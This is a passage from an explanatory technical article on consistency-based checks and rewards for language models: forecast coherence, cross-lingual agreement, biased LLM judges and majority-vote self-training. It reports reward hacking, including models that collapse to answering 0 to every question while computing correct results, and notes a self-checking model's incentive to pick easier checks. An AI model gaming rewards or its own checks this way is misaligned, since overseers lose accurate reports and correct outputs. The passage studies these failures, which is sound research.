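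Current models have largely learned some of the rules. In English-language tests in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone. This mistake is famous in psychology, so training text must contain many discussions of it. On a less familiar test of whether forecasts rise with the size of a dose, the same models reversed the order in 29 to 33 per cent of cases.

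### Forcing forecasts to agree

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate, and early attempts were discouraging. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the ones a trader would have used to exploit them. This improved consistency on the rules they enforced, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. The accuracy result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a better total score for a question and its related questions together, because the researchers scored only the original question.

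Yuan and colleagues ran a more thorough test in November 2026. GPT-5.1 searched the web and made forecasts for groups of about seven related questions, with its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read each group and revised the forecasts. Its training gave roughly equal weight to three aims: matching the real outcomes of past questions, obeying the laws of probability, and staying close to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The researchers tested it on 1,587 later questions and removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

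| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and other sum-to-1 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the consistency aim | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
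| GPT-5.1 asked to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The full method made forecasts more accurate and more consistent, but the consistency aim didn't cause the gain in accuracy. Accuracy improved about as much without it, and the small difference between the two versions could easily be chance. Most of the improvement depended on reading the reasons, and the revising model had learned from real outcomes, which served as an anchor. The clearest warning is in the last row, where GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule when asked to, but its forecasts got worse.

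Consistency did have some value of its own. A coherent forecaster would score the same on a question and its negation, but GPT-5.1 originally scored 0.152 on the questions as written and 0.176 on their negations. After revision, the scores were about 0.138 and 0.141, so someone who had asked the negated versions would have gained more.

Training on consistency is riskier. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on facts with known answers and added a penalty equal to the profit of a trader betting against the model. The typical negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, accuracy on simple chains of reasoning dropped to chance. Some of the failed models answered 0.5 to everything, and others gave confident answers that were consistent with each other but no longer related to the truth.

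Dragonevskiy then also scored the model on whether it judged the trader's statements correctly, where the answers were known. With this addition, eight of ten runs succeeded, and accuracy on new facts was 85 per cent, about the same as the 83 per cent without the penalty. With a model of 7 billion parameters, one of four runs still collapsed. These are one author's experiments on small models, but the failures are what we would expect when a false set of answers can satisfy the reward.

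### Agreement between languages

Translation is a form of paraphrase, so a mathematics question should have the same answer in Spanish and Bengali. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used agreement across languages as a training reward. They had Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 school mathematics questions from English into other languages, without providing the answers. Each model then answered every version 32 times. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share of all answers across languages, so an answer with a 40 per cent share earned −0.9 and one with 5 per cent earned −3.0.

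Average accuracy over 11 languages rose from 33.1 to 40.9 per cent for the smallest model, from 44.2 to 59.3 for the middle one and from 55.2 to 76.9 for the largest. The gains partly carried over to languages outside the training set. Accuracy fell in English for the smallest model and in Swahili for the middle one, but each fall was about two points on a test of 250 questions and could be due to chance.

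The researchers also tried taking the target from English alone. For the middle model, this gave an average accuracy of 61.0 per cent, slightly better than the 59.6 per cent from combining all the languages. Rewarding agreement only within each language gave 48.8 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the stronger languages, such as English.

If the model usually gives the same wrong answer in English, the reward pushes it to give that answer in Bengali too, even when its Bengali answer was right. Elhady and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, and average accuracy can't show it because gains can hide the losses. The middle model started at 78.6 per cent in English and 30 per cent in Bengali. If its mistakes in the two languages were independent, only the English answer would be right on about 55 per cent of questions, and only the Bengali answer on about 6 per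 cent. Copying English would then greatly improve Bengali accuracy while replacing about a fifth of the correct Bengali answers with wrong ones. Detecting this would require counting the questions that the model answered correctly in Bengali before training but answered afterwards with the wrong English answer.

Mistranslation is another risk, because it may give the two versions different right answers, which makes the constraint false. Elhady and colleagues accept some noise from this. Training on human translations increased the gain for the smallest model but made no difference for the largest.

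### Who writes the related questions

All these checks need related questions, and models increasingly write them. One danger is that the questions aren't related in the way they are supposed to be. In Yuan and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the questions and a model judge checked them. The judge rejected one of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 sets of alternatives meant to cover every possibility exactly once. People then examined 150 of the approved groups and found no errors, so this danger seems manageable for simple relations.

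Missing questions are harder to notice. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding an event to the set can never lower their measure of inconsistency, so dropping questions can never make a model look less consistent. A model that writes its own checks and gets a reward for passing them would therefore have an incentive to ask fewer or easier questions.

Even when the number of questions is fixed, a model could improve its consistency score by choosing questions that are less connected. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events. In some sets, four of the events were the complete set of ways in which a fifth could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that of the fifth. In others, the joint events didn't form a complete set, so their probabilities had no required sum. The connected sets exposed more inconsistency.

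A model that sees all the questions together can make its answers consistent with each other. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. A check is harder to pass if the model answers each question in a separate session, without knowing what the other questions are.

There are several ways to choose related questions without leaving the choice to the model under test. Andrews and Sarkar built their events from a fixed grid, so they knew the logical relations in advance. A constitution supplies some related questions, because a judge's verdict on the whole ruleset should fit its verdicts on the individual rules. Paleka and colleagues suggest training an adversary to write the checks that a model is most likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tried a limited version, in which a small network chose bets from a pool of four genuine relations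 and four false ones instead of writing questions. It learned to put 75 per cent of its money on the genuine relations.

An adversary writing the questions may also share the model's blind spots. Suppose the model that names Sydney as Australia's capital would correctly answer that the capital is on Lake Burley Griffin and that the lake isn't in Sydney. Asking all three questions would reveal the contradiction, but an adversary with the same misconception might never ask them.

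## Preference and rule judgments in self-rewarding and constitutional training

A model that judges answers should give consistent verdicts. If it prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when B is shown first. If it decides that an answer breaks one rule in a constitution, it shouldn't decide that the answer complies with the whole constitution. Checks for such conflicts expose verdicts that depend on something irrelevant, such as order, but they don't expose a judge that applies the wrong standard every time.

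### From verdicts to rewards

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength. If answer A is stronger than answer B by *d*, A wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>). A difference of 0.1 gives A a 52 per cent chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent. A reward model learns these strengths from the judge's verdicts. Direct preference optimisation derives them from the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the answers. Either way, a wrong verdict pushes the strengths in the wrong direction unless other verdicts outweigh it.

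When training uses written rules, the judge can instead read a single answer and decide whether it breaks a rule. Developers typically have the judge check the answer against each rule separately, then combine the verdicts into a reward, according to Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*.

### What each check varies

All the available checks change something that shouldn't matter and look for an effect on the verdicts:

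| Check | What changes | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Which answer comes first | The same answer wins |
| Transitivity | Which two of several answers the judge compares | The preferences form a ranking |
| Repetition | Only chance | The verdict stays the same |
| Stability between rounds | The model, after more training | The ranking of the same answers stays the same |
| Rule alone and in the full set | Which other rules the judge can see | An answer that breaks one rule breaks the set |

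A consistency check can detect only errors that depend on what it varies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs of answers again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Swapping the answers revealed this bias, but repeating the judgments did not, because the order stayed the same.

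Transitivity and repetition also measure different things. A judge that produces a new random ranking on each run never contradicts itself within a run, but its rankings differ between runs. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models rank households for homelessness services and patients for emergency care. A Llama model had the fewest circular preferences, but a Qwen model's rankings were the most stable between runs. Pokharel and colleagues note that neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias.

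Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which always prefers the longer answer, compares six answers of different lengths. Across all 15 pairs, each shown in both orders, its preferences contain no conflicts or cycles and rank the answers from longest to shortest. The ranking also stays the same after repetition or further training, as long as the preference for length remains. The judge gets a perfect score on these checks whether each longer answer is better than the last, which makes all 15 preferences right, or worse, which makes them all wrong.

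The check on rules can fail in the same way. A judge that marks every short answer as breaking every rule will reach the same verdict whether it is given one rule or all of them.

In self-rewarding training, this judge would pick the longest answer as the winner of each preference pair and the shortest as the loser. The next version of the model would write longer answers, and the judge would reward those too.

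A different consistency check could catch this judge. We could pad an answer with repetition and see whether the verdict changes. This requires no answer key, but someone must first suspect that length affects the verdict and know that the padding adds nothing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also requires a verdict to change when a small edit alters the quality the judge is meant to assess. For example, replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower an answer's rank even though its length stays the same. This test needs an anchor, because someone must know which date is right.

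### Length and style preferences in real judges

Real judges are less extreme, and they don't all lean the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair a longer version of the other that added no new facts. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The style score is the same difference for answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

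| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The style scores average over both orders, so a preference for one position can't explain them. When Soumik recorded a tie wherever the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, the style scores changed by at most about 0.06. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97 per cent for the judges other than GPT-4o. Two readers are a small sample, but the gap is large for most of these judges.

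Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length when they tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, on ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including the Llama and Gemini models that strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. One likely reason is that ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a length preference that matters mainly between equally good answers would hardly show. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt for the judges and warn against generalizing from it.

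Some reward models favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Four chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy, and the accuracy of one fell from 81 to 56 per cent. The fifth had the opposite bias, with 50 per cent accuracy when the correct solution was concise and 84 per cent when it was wordy. A transitivity check would not detect either bias.

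Comparing judges with people doesn't fully solve this problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a program that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore match about two thirds of those votes without assessing the content. This doesn't prove that the voters were judging by appearance, because good answers may tend to look different from bad ones.

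Written rules don't necessarily remove such biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that answers also grew longer during training with written criteria. Criteria that required something to be present made up 90 per cent of the total weight, and longer answers met more of them.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found a similar problem with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google's Gemma model compared answers using Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

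### Whether more consistent judges are more accurate

A biased judge can be consistent, but consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy across the judges that developers use. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each model compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two verdicts conflicted on 7 per cent of pairs in an easy set, where models of very different ability had written the answers, and on 25 per cent in a hard set, where one model had written all six. Self-rewarding training is more like the hard set because the same model writes all the answers to a prompt.

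Feng and colleagues also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, this was an average of 4.08 of the 30 verdicts per question. If the answers have a true ranking, at least 14 per cent of the model's verdicts were wrong. Most of the changes were needed because verdicts conflicted when the order of the two answers was swapped. This happened on 25 per cent of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, and each conflict requires at least one change. Making the verdicts transitive added only about a third of a change per question.

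More consistent judges made fewer errors. The rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was about 0.8 on one benchmark and nearly 0.9 on another. As with forecasters, some of this correlation probably reflects general ability, since the 13 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a weaker relationship. They had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality, then compared the rankings with human ratings. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, these were the rank correlations between each measure and the accuracy of the ranking:

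| Measure of consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same verdict after an order swap, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Same verdict, pairs that people rated close together | 0.25 |
| Same verdict, pairs that people rated far apart | 0.90 |
| Share of groups of three that break transitivity | −0.61 |

Only the correlation for pairs far apart in strength was clearly distinguishable from chance, although 12 combinations are too few to rule out moderate correlations for the other pairs. The Bradley–Terry model explains why distance matters. Reversing a verdict changes its log probability by *d*, the difference in strength between the two answers. A reversal is therefore strong evidence of an error when *d* is large, but even a good judge will often reverse its verdict when *d* is close to zero, and this does little harm to the ranking.

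Gemma-3-4B was the most extreme case, giving the same verdict on a pair of school texts only 22 per cent of the time when their order was swapped, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ratings. Whenever Gemma's verdicts conflicted, it had chosen the text shown first both times. Counting those pairs as ties removed the effect of position and kept the preferences that held in both orders.

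The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. For one of their benchmarks, Feng and colleagues measured consistency on the easy set, whose answers differed widely in quality, and Brocai and Becker also found a strong relationship for such answers. A developer who wants to use consistency to choose a judge should therefore measure it on answers that clearly differ in quality, but establishing that they differ again requires an anchor.

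Pure circles were rare in Brocai and Becker's data once they had combined the two orders. In most failures of transitivity, the judge instead called A and B equal and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This needn't be an error, because the differences between A and B and between B and C may each be too small to notice, while the difference between A and C is large enough.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also links transitivity to ability, reporting that GPT-3.5 Turbo was less transitive than GPT-4 Turbo. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges became more accurate and less transitive when they reasoned step by step before comparing two answers.

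A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues had judges write their criteria once per question and apply them to every pair of answers. This led to 16 per cent fewer conflicts between verdicts when the order of the answers was changed. Fixed criteria probably help because the judge stops changing its standard from pair to pair. But a judge could also apply a bad criterion consistently, such as preferring the longer answer.

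The common practice of recording a tie when a judge's verdict changes after the two answers are swapped has mixed effects. In Soumik's tests, it raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 1 to 5 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. These ties would do less damage in training than in a test, since a developer can drop tied pairs instead of counting them as errors.

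### Agreement between rounds in CREAM

Self-rewarding training also allows comparisons between versions of the judge, since each round already produces a new one. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between successive versions to reduce the model's confidence in its preferences. They reasoned that two versions will often disagree about answers of similar quality, and that forcing a choice between such answers adds noise to the training signal.

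Wang and colleagues worked with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters, which are poor at grading answers when asked to. They therefore used a reward that requires no written verdict:

> reward = log *p*<sub>current</sub>(answer) − log *p*<sub>original</sub>(answer)

An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more probable. In each round, the procedure works as follows:

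1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous one each rank the five answers by reward.
3. The procedure finds the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order, and averages it over all prompts. Call the result *C*.
4. The model trains on its best and worst answers to each prompt, with weight *C* on preferring the best and weight 1 − *C* on preferring the worst.

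If *C* is 0.8, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives the best answer an 80 per cent chance of beating the worst. Ordinary preference training would keep pushing that chance towards 100 per cent. CREAM uses the same *C* for every pair in a round, so when the rankings have been unstable overall, it lowers confidence in all the pairs rather than just the doubtful ones.

The researchers ran two rounds and tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and one of school mathematics problems:

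| Training | Llama 3, average accuracy | Llama 2, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Fixed discount, chosen by hand | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model, with help from correct answers | 82.1% | 59.4% |

CREAM prevented the collapse that ordinary self-rewarding caused in Llama 2, but a fixed discount that ignored agreement between rounds also prevented it. For that model, nearly all the benefit came from training less confidently. For Llama 3, the fixed discount accounted for only about 0.6 of the 2.7 points by which CREAM beat ordinary self-rewarding, so measuring agreement seems to have helped.

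Under CREAM, agreement between successive Llama 3 models rose from 73 to 92 per cent of pairs. But the models ranked at most about 70 per cent of pairs correctly on two sets with known answers. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two versions would have agreed on the wrong preference for at least 22 per cent of them. A model trained with less confidence changes less between rounds, so some of the rise in agreement may have occurred only because the two versions had become more alike.

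The previous version is a poor check on errors both versions share. With the length-preferring judge, the two rankings would be identical, *C* would be 1, and CREAM would train on every preference at full confidence. A more independent comparison should do better. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the previous version with an external reward model in the first round. Llama 2's average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 50.2 per cent, but Llama 3's barely changed.

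### One rule alone and among 57

In constitutional training, a judge can consider a rule by itself or as part of the whole document. Liao and colleagues tested whether a judge reaches the same result either way. They used 500 exchanges between users and AI systems and a simplified version of the 57 rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The six judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Olmo-3-32B and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

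Each judge considered every rule in a separate call. It also read all 57 in a single call, in which it had to give a verdict on each rule before giving one on the whole set. The judge could answer "yes", "unsure" or "no" to the question of whether the exchange broke a rule, which the researchers scored as 1, ½ and 0. Since an exchange that breaks any rule breaks the set, they required that

> verdict on the set = highest of the separate verdicts on its rules

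With two randomly chosen rules, roughly 10 to 30 per cent of exchanges failed this test, depending on the judge. With all 57 rules, between 40 and 80 per cent failed.

In one exchange, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The AI system replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but judged that it broke no rules when given the whole set.

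Within a single response, the verdict on the set almost always matched the verdicts on the individual rules, so the judges weren't making mistakes when they combined them. The inconsistency appeared only in comparisons between separate calls, as it did with forecasts. A developer who looked only at single responses would have found hardly any.

Each judge's verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount on between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency in the full set. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as the rule to be concise and conversational. But all six judges also became less likely to find a breach of a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

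Inconsistency could rise with the number of rules even if judges don't become worse as rulesets grow. Suppose a judge's verdicts on full rulesets are always right, but when it checks each rule in a separate call, it wrongly finds a breach of that rule in 2 per cent of exchanges. If these false alarms are independent, an exchange that breaks no rules has a 4 per cent chance of at least one false alarm with two rules and a 68 per cent chance with 57. A judge that is too strict about single rules could therefore produce the same pattern as one that is too lenient about the whole set. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts with which to tell these explanations apart, and they point out that the Model Spec doesn't come with any.

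### Training the judge or rewriting the rules

Asking judges for a verdict on each rule in turn didn't reliably reduce inconsistency. Compared with asking only for an overall verdict, this reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B by reinforcement learning. They recorded the original model's separate verdicts on each rule and rewarded the model during training when its verdict on the full set matched the highest of them. They also added a penalty to discourage it from changing its verdicts on individual rules instead. On exchanges that the model hadn't trained on, inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. Training changed 36.4 per cent of the model's verdicts on the full set but only 3.7 per cent of those on single rules. The model still used all three answers, so it hadn't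 learned to find a breach every time.

Liao and colleagues rewarded the judge for making its full-set verdicts match its separate verdicts. They write that training the separate verdicts to match the full-set verdicts would be "equally valid". That would also reduce inconsistency, but it would produce a more lenient judge. The check identifies a conflict, and the developer chooses which verdict to keep. If the separate verdicts were too strict, the training would have spread that error to the full-set verdicts. Liao and colleagues didn't test how either kind of judge would affect a model trained on its rewards.

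A procedure called RuleForge changes the rules while keeping the judge the same. One program revises the ruleset, and another searches for exchanges on which the revised rules are still ambiguous, meaning that a panel of judges disagrees. In this experiment, the panel was Gemma-4-31B with 12 different instructions for interpreting rules. A penalty discourages revisions that depart from the original intent.

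Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two rulesets with the highest training scores. With these rulesets, 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of new exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4 per cent went from consistent to inconsistent. Both rulesets contained new rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Making a rule clearer can also change what it requires, so the researchers say people should check every revised ruleset.

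### When context should change the verdict

The test assumes that an answer that violates one rule always violates the rules as a whole, but legal interpretation gives a reason to doubt this. Courts read each provision in light of the whole document (the Whole-Text Canon) and prefer interpretations that make its provisions compatible (the Harmonious-Reading Canon).

Suppose a constitution requires a model to be concise and to explain serious risks. A long answer about a dangerous combination of medicines might break the first rule when the judge sees only that rule, but comply with the two rules together. The lenient verdict is then right, and the inconsistency arises because the check wrongly requires any answer that breaks one rule to break the two together. This may explain some of the leniency that Liao and colleagues found on rules about style.

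Liao and colleagues accept that context can properly change a rule's meaning, but they object that judge models make these adjustments without anyone deciding on them. Legal systems usually settle conflicts openly, through the wording of a statute or an established order of priority. In the United States, for example, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. A judge model may instead treat an absolute rule as one consideration among many, even when the ruleset states which rules come first. Liao and colleagues found similar inconsistency when they restored the Model Spec's original hierarchy.

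The people who wrote the rules could settle a sample of these conflicts by saying which verdict they intended. They might accept a longer answer that explains a risk, but refuse any exception to the rule against pursuing unauthorised objectives. Developers would then know which verdicts to train towards for each rule, and would not have to apply one direction to all 57.

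## Majority vote as a training reward

A model trained to make its own answers agree can do so either by solving problems more reliably or by repeating the same mistake. Training on majority votes has often raised accuracy a great deal, sometimes nearly as much as training on correct answers. But in some of the same runs, the model later ended up giving almost the same answer to every question.

### One update with 16 samples

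*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest majority-vote reward, in which a response earns 1 if its answer matches the most common answer to the question and 0 otherwise. At each step, the model writes 32 responses to each of 16 questions. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The updated model writes the responses for the next step, so the majority answers that serve as labels change as the model does.

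Suppose a model answers one question 16 times. Nine responses end in 12, four in 15 and three in 18. The average reward is 9/16, or 0.56, so the responses ending in 12 are 0.44 above average and the others are 0.56 below it. To see how this changes the probabilities, we can use a simplified model like the one in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), which has a single adjustable score for each answer. In its simplest form, an update adds this amount to an answer's score, multiplied by a step size:

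> (share of samples with that answer) × (reward for that answer − average reward)

The table shows one update with a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect easy to see. The last column shows what would happen if 15 were the correct answer and we rewarded that instead.

| Final answer | Samples | Probability before | After rewarding the majority | After rewarding 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
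| 12 | 9 | 56% | 65% | 50% |
| 15 | 4 | 25% | 20% | 31% |
| 18 | 3 | 19% | 15% | 18% |

The majority-vote reward doesn't depend on the correct answer, so the update is the same whether 12 or 15 is correct. It raises the model's accuracy on this question from 56 to 65 per cent if 12 is correct, but lowers it from 25 to 20 per cent if 15 is correct.

Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that this increases the penalty for disagreeing as the majority grows. With nine of 16 responses in the majority, each majority response scores +0.88 and each of the others −1.13. With 15 in the majority, the scores are +0.26 and −3.87. The one response that disagrees then gets the largest penalty, even if it is the only correct one.

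### Convergence on the first favourite

*Co-RL* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward strengthens whichever answer the model currently favours, right or wrong. Each update therefore tends to reinforce the previous one, and if training continues, the model should converge on the answer it favoured at the start.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that the convergence is geometric, so the gap between the majority answer's probability and 100 per cent shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. For example, if each step doubled the odds in favour of 12, its probability would go from 56 per cent to 72, 84, 91 and 95. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes it more probable. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar result without the first assumption, but for an idealised process with no sampling noise.

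With real samples, luck can change the result. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 45 per cent of the time, the right answer wins a vote of 16 samples about 35 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. A few lucky votes early in training could therefore make it the more likely answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* treats training as a race that an answer wins when its probability reaches 95 per cent. In the experiments that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions had a winner and no other answer later overtook it, so luck apparently can't save the right answer once a wrong one has won.

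If training on one question didn't affect the answers to others, it could at best make single answers as accurate as the original majority vote. Suppose a model's individual answers are right 55 per cent of the time and its majority answers are right on 70 per cent of questions. If the model learned to always give its majority answer, its accuracy would rise to 70 per cent. On the other 30 per cent of questions, it would no longer give the right answers it had sometimes given before. Its samples would also agree on every question, so people could no longer use disagreement between them to detect errors.

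### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever set it had trained on. With two of the sets, its peak accuracy essentially matched that of a model trained on correct answers.

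The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly competition-style problems. At first, accuracy rose as quickly as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 per cent of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. At the same time, the model's reward from its own votes suddenly rose, and its outputs moved much further from those of the original model. After the collapse, a typical response was a nearly random string of text followed by a standard final answer that hardly depended on the question. Training for more than two passes through an easier set also ended in collapse.

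Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every question. This is worse than converging on its most common answer to each question, which would still be right wherever the majority was correct.

The collapse didn't happen when the researchers trained on only the 30 problems of a 2024 competition. The model soon gave a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training stopped having an effect at that point. When all the samples for a question agree, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so training keeps rewarding any habit that increases agreement.

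Even before any collapse, agreement can also rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 30 problems. When the reward was based on majority votes, the share of samples that matched the majority rose much faster than when it was based on correct answers. It reached its limit after about 125 steps, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time.

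Studies differ greatly on how close majority votes come to correct answers, partly because they test different things. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, tested three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems separate from the training data:

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own votes | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
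| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Yang, Xia and colleagues instead trained models on the test questions. Training on majority votes raised average accuracy over three test sets from 33 to 52 per cent, while training on the correct answers raised it to 79 per cent. But the model trained on the correct answers could do well by memorising them, so the results on separate questions are a better guide to what a model has learned.

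### A model that answered 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a collapsed model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question.

On a question about preparing a sugar solution of a certain strength, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave its final answer as 0. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples also gave 0 as their final answer. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model could earn a majority-vote reward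 by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

The model could evidently still solve these problems, but it had learned not to report the solutions. The samples for each question agree perfectly, so the errors are consistent, but two other checks would have caught them. One compares final answers across unrelated questions, since those answers should rarely all be the same. The other checks whether the reasoning in a response supports its final answer. Rahman and colleagues used a model judge for this second check in other experiments, although a response can pass it if the reasoning and the answer are both wrong.

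Most of the models Rahman and colleagues tested did badly when majority votes were the reward. Of the models they trained on 1,024 mathematics or science questions, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, improved and stayed stable. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on mathematics even as its reward rose, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen it improve. Rahman and colleagues trained for 496 steps in their standard experiments and longer in at least one case, so the length of training may explain part of the difference.

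Training before reinforcement learning also mattered. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The model then improved under a majority-vote reward, but it did not improve when they left the reasoning out of the worked solutions.

### Why wrong votes can still train well

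The convergence theorems treat each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this sharing is why training can work even when many votes are wrong.

Each question in a batch contributes a change to the model's parameters, and training applies the sum of these changes. When the majority answer is correct, rewarding agreement with the majority produces the same change as rewarding the correct answer. The sums under the two rewards therefore differ only because of questions where the majority is wrong.

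We can think of each contribution as an arrow. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the sum of *n* errors grows only in proportion to √*n*. Contributions from correct answers partly point the same way, because skills such as careful algebra help with many questions, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to *n*. The errors become a problem if they share a direction too. Wilson and colleagues express this condition as a formula for *R*, the part of the error that changes the direction of the update, relative to the size of the correct update:

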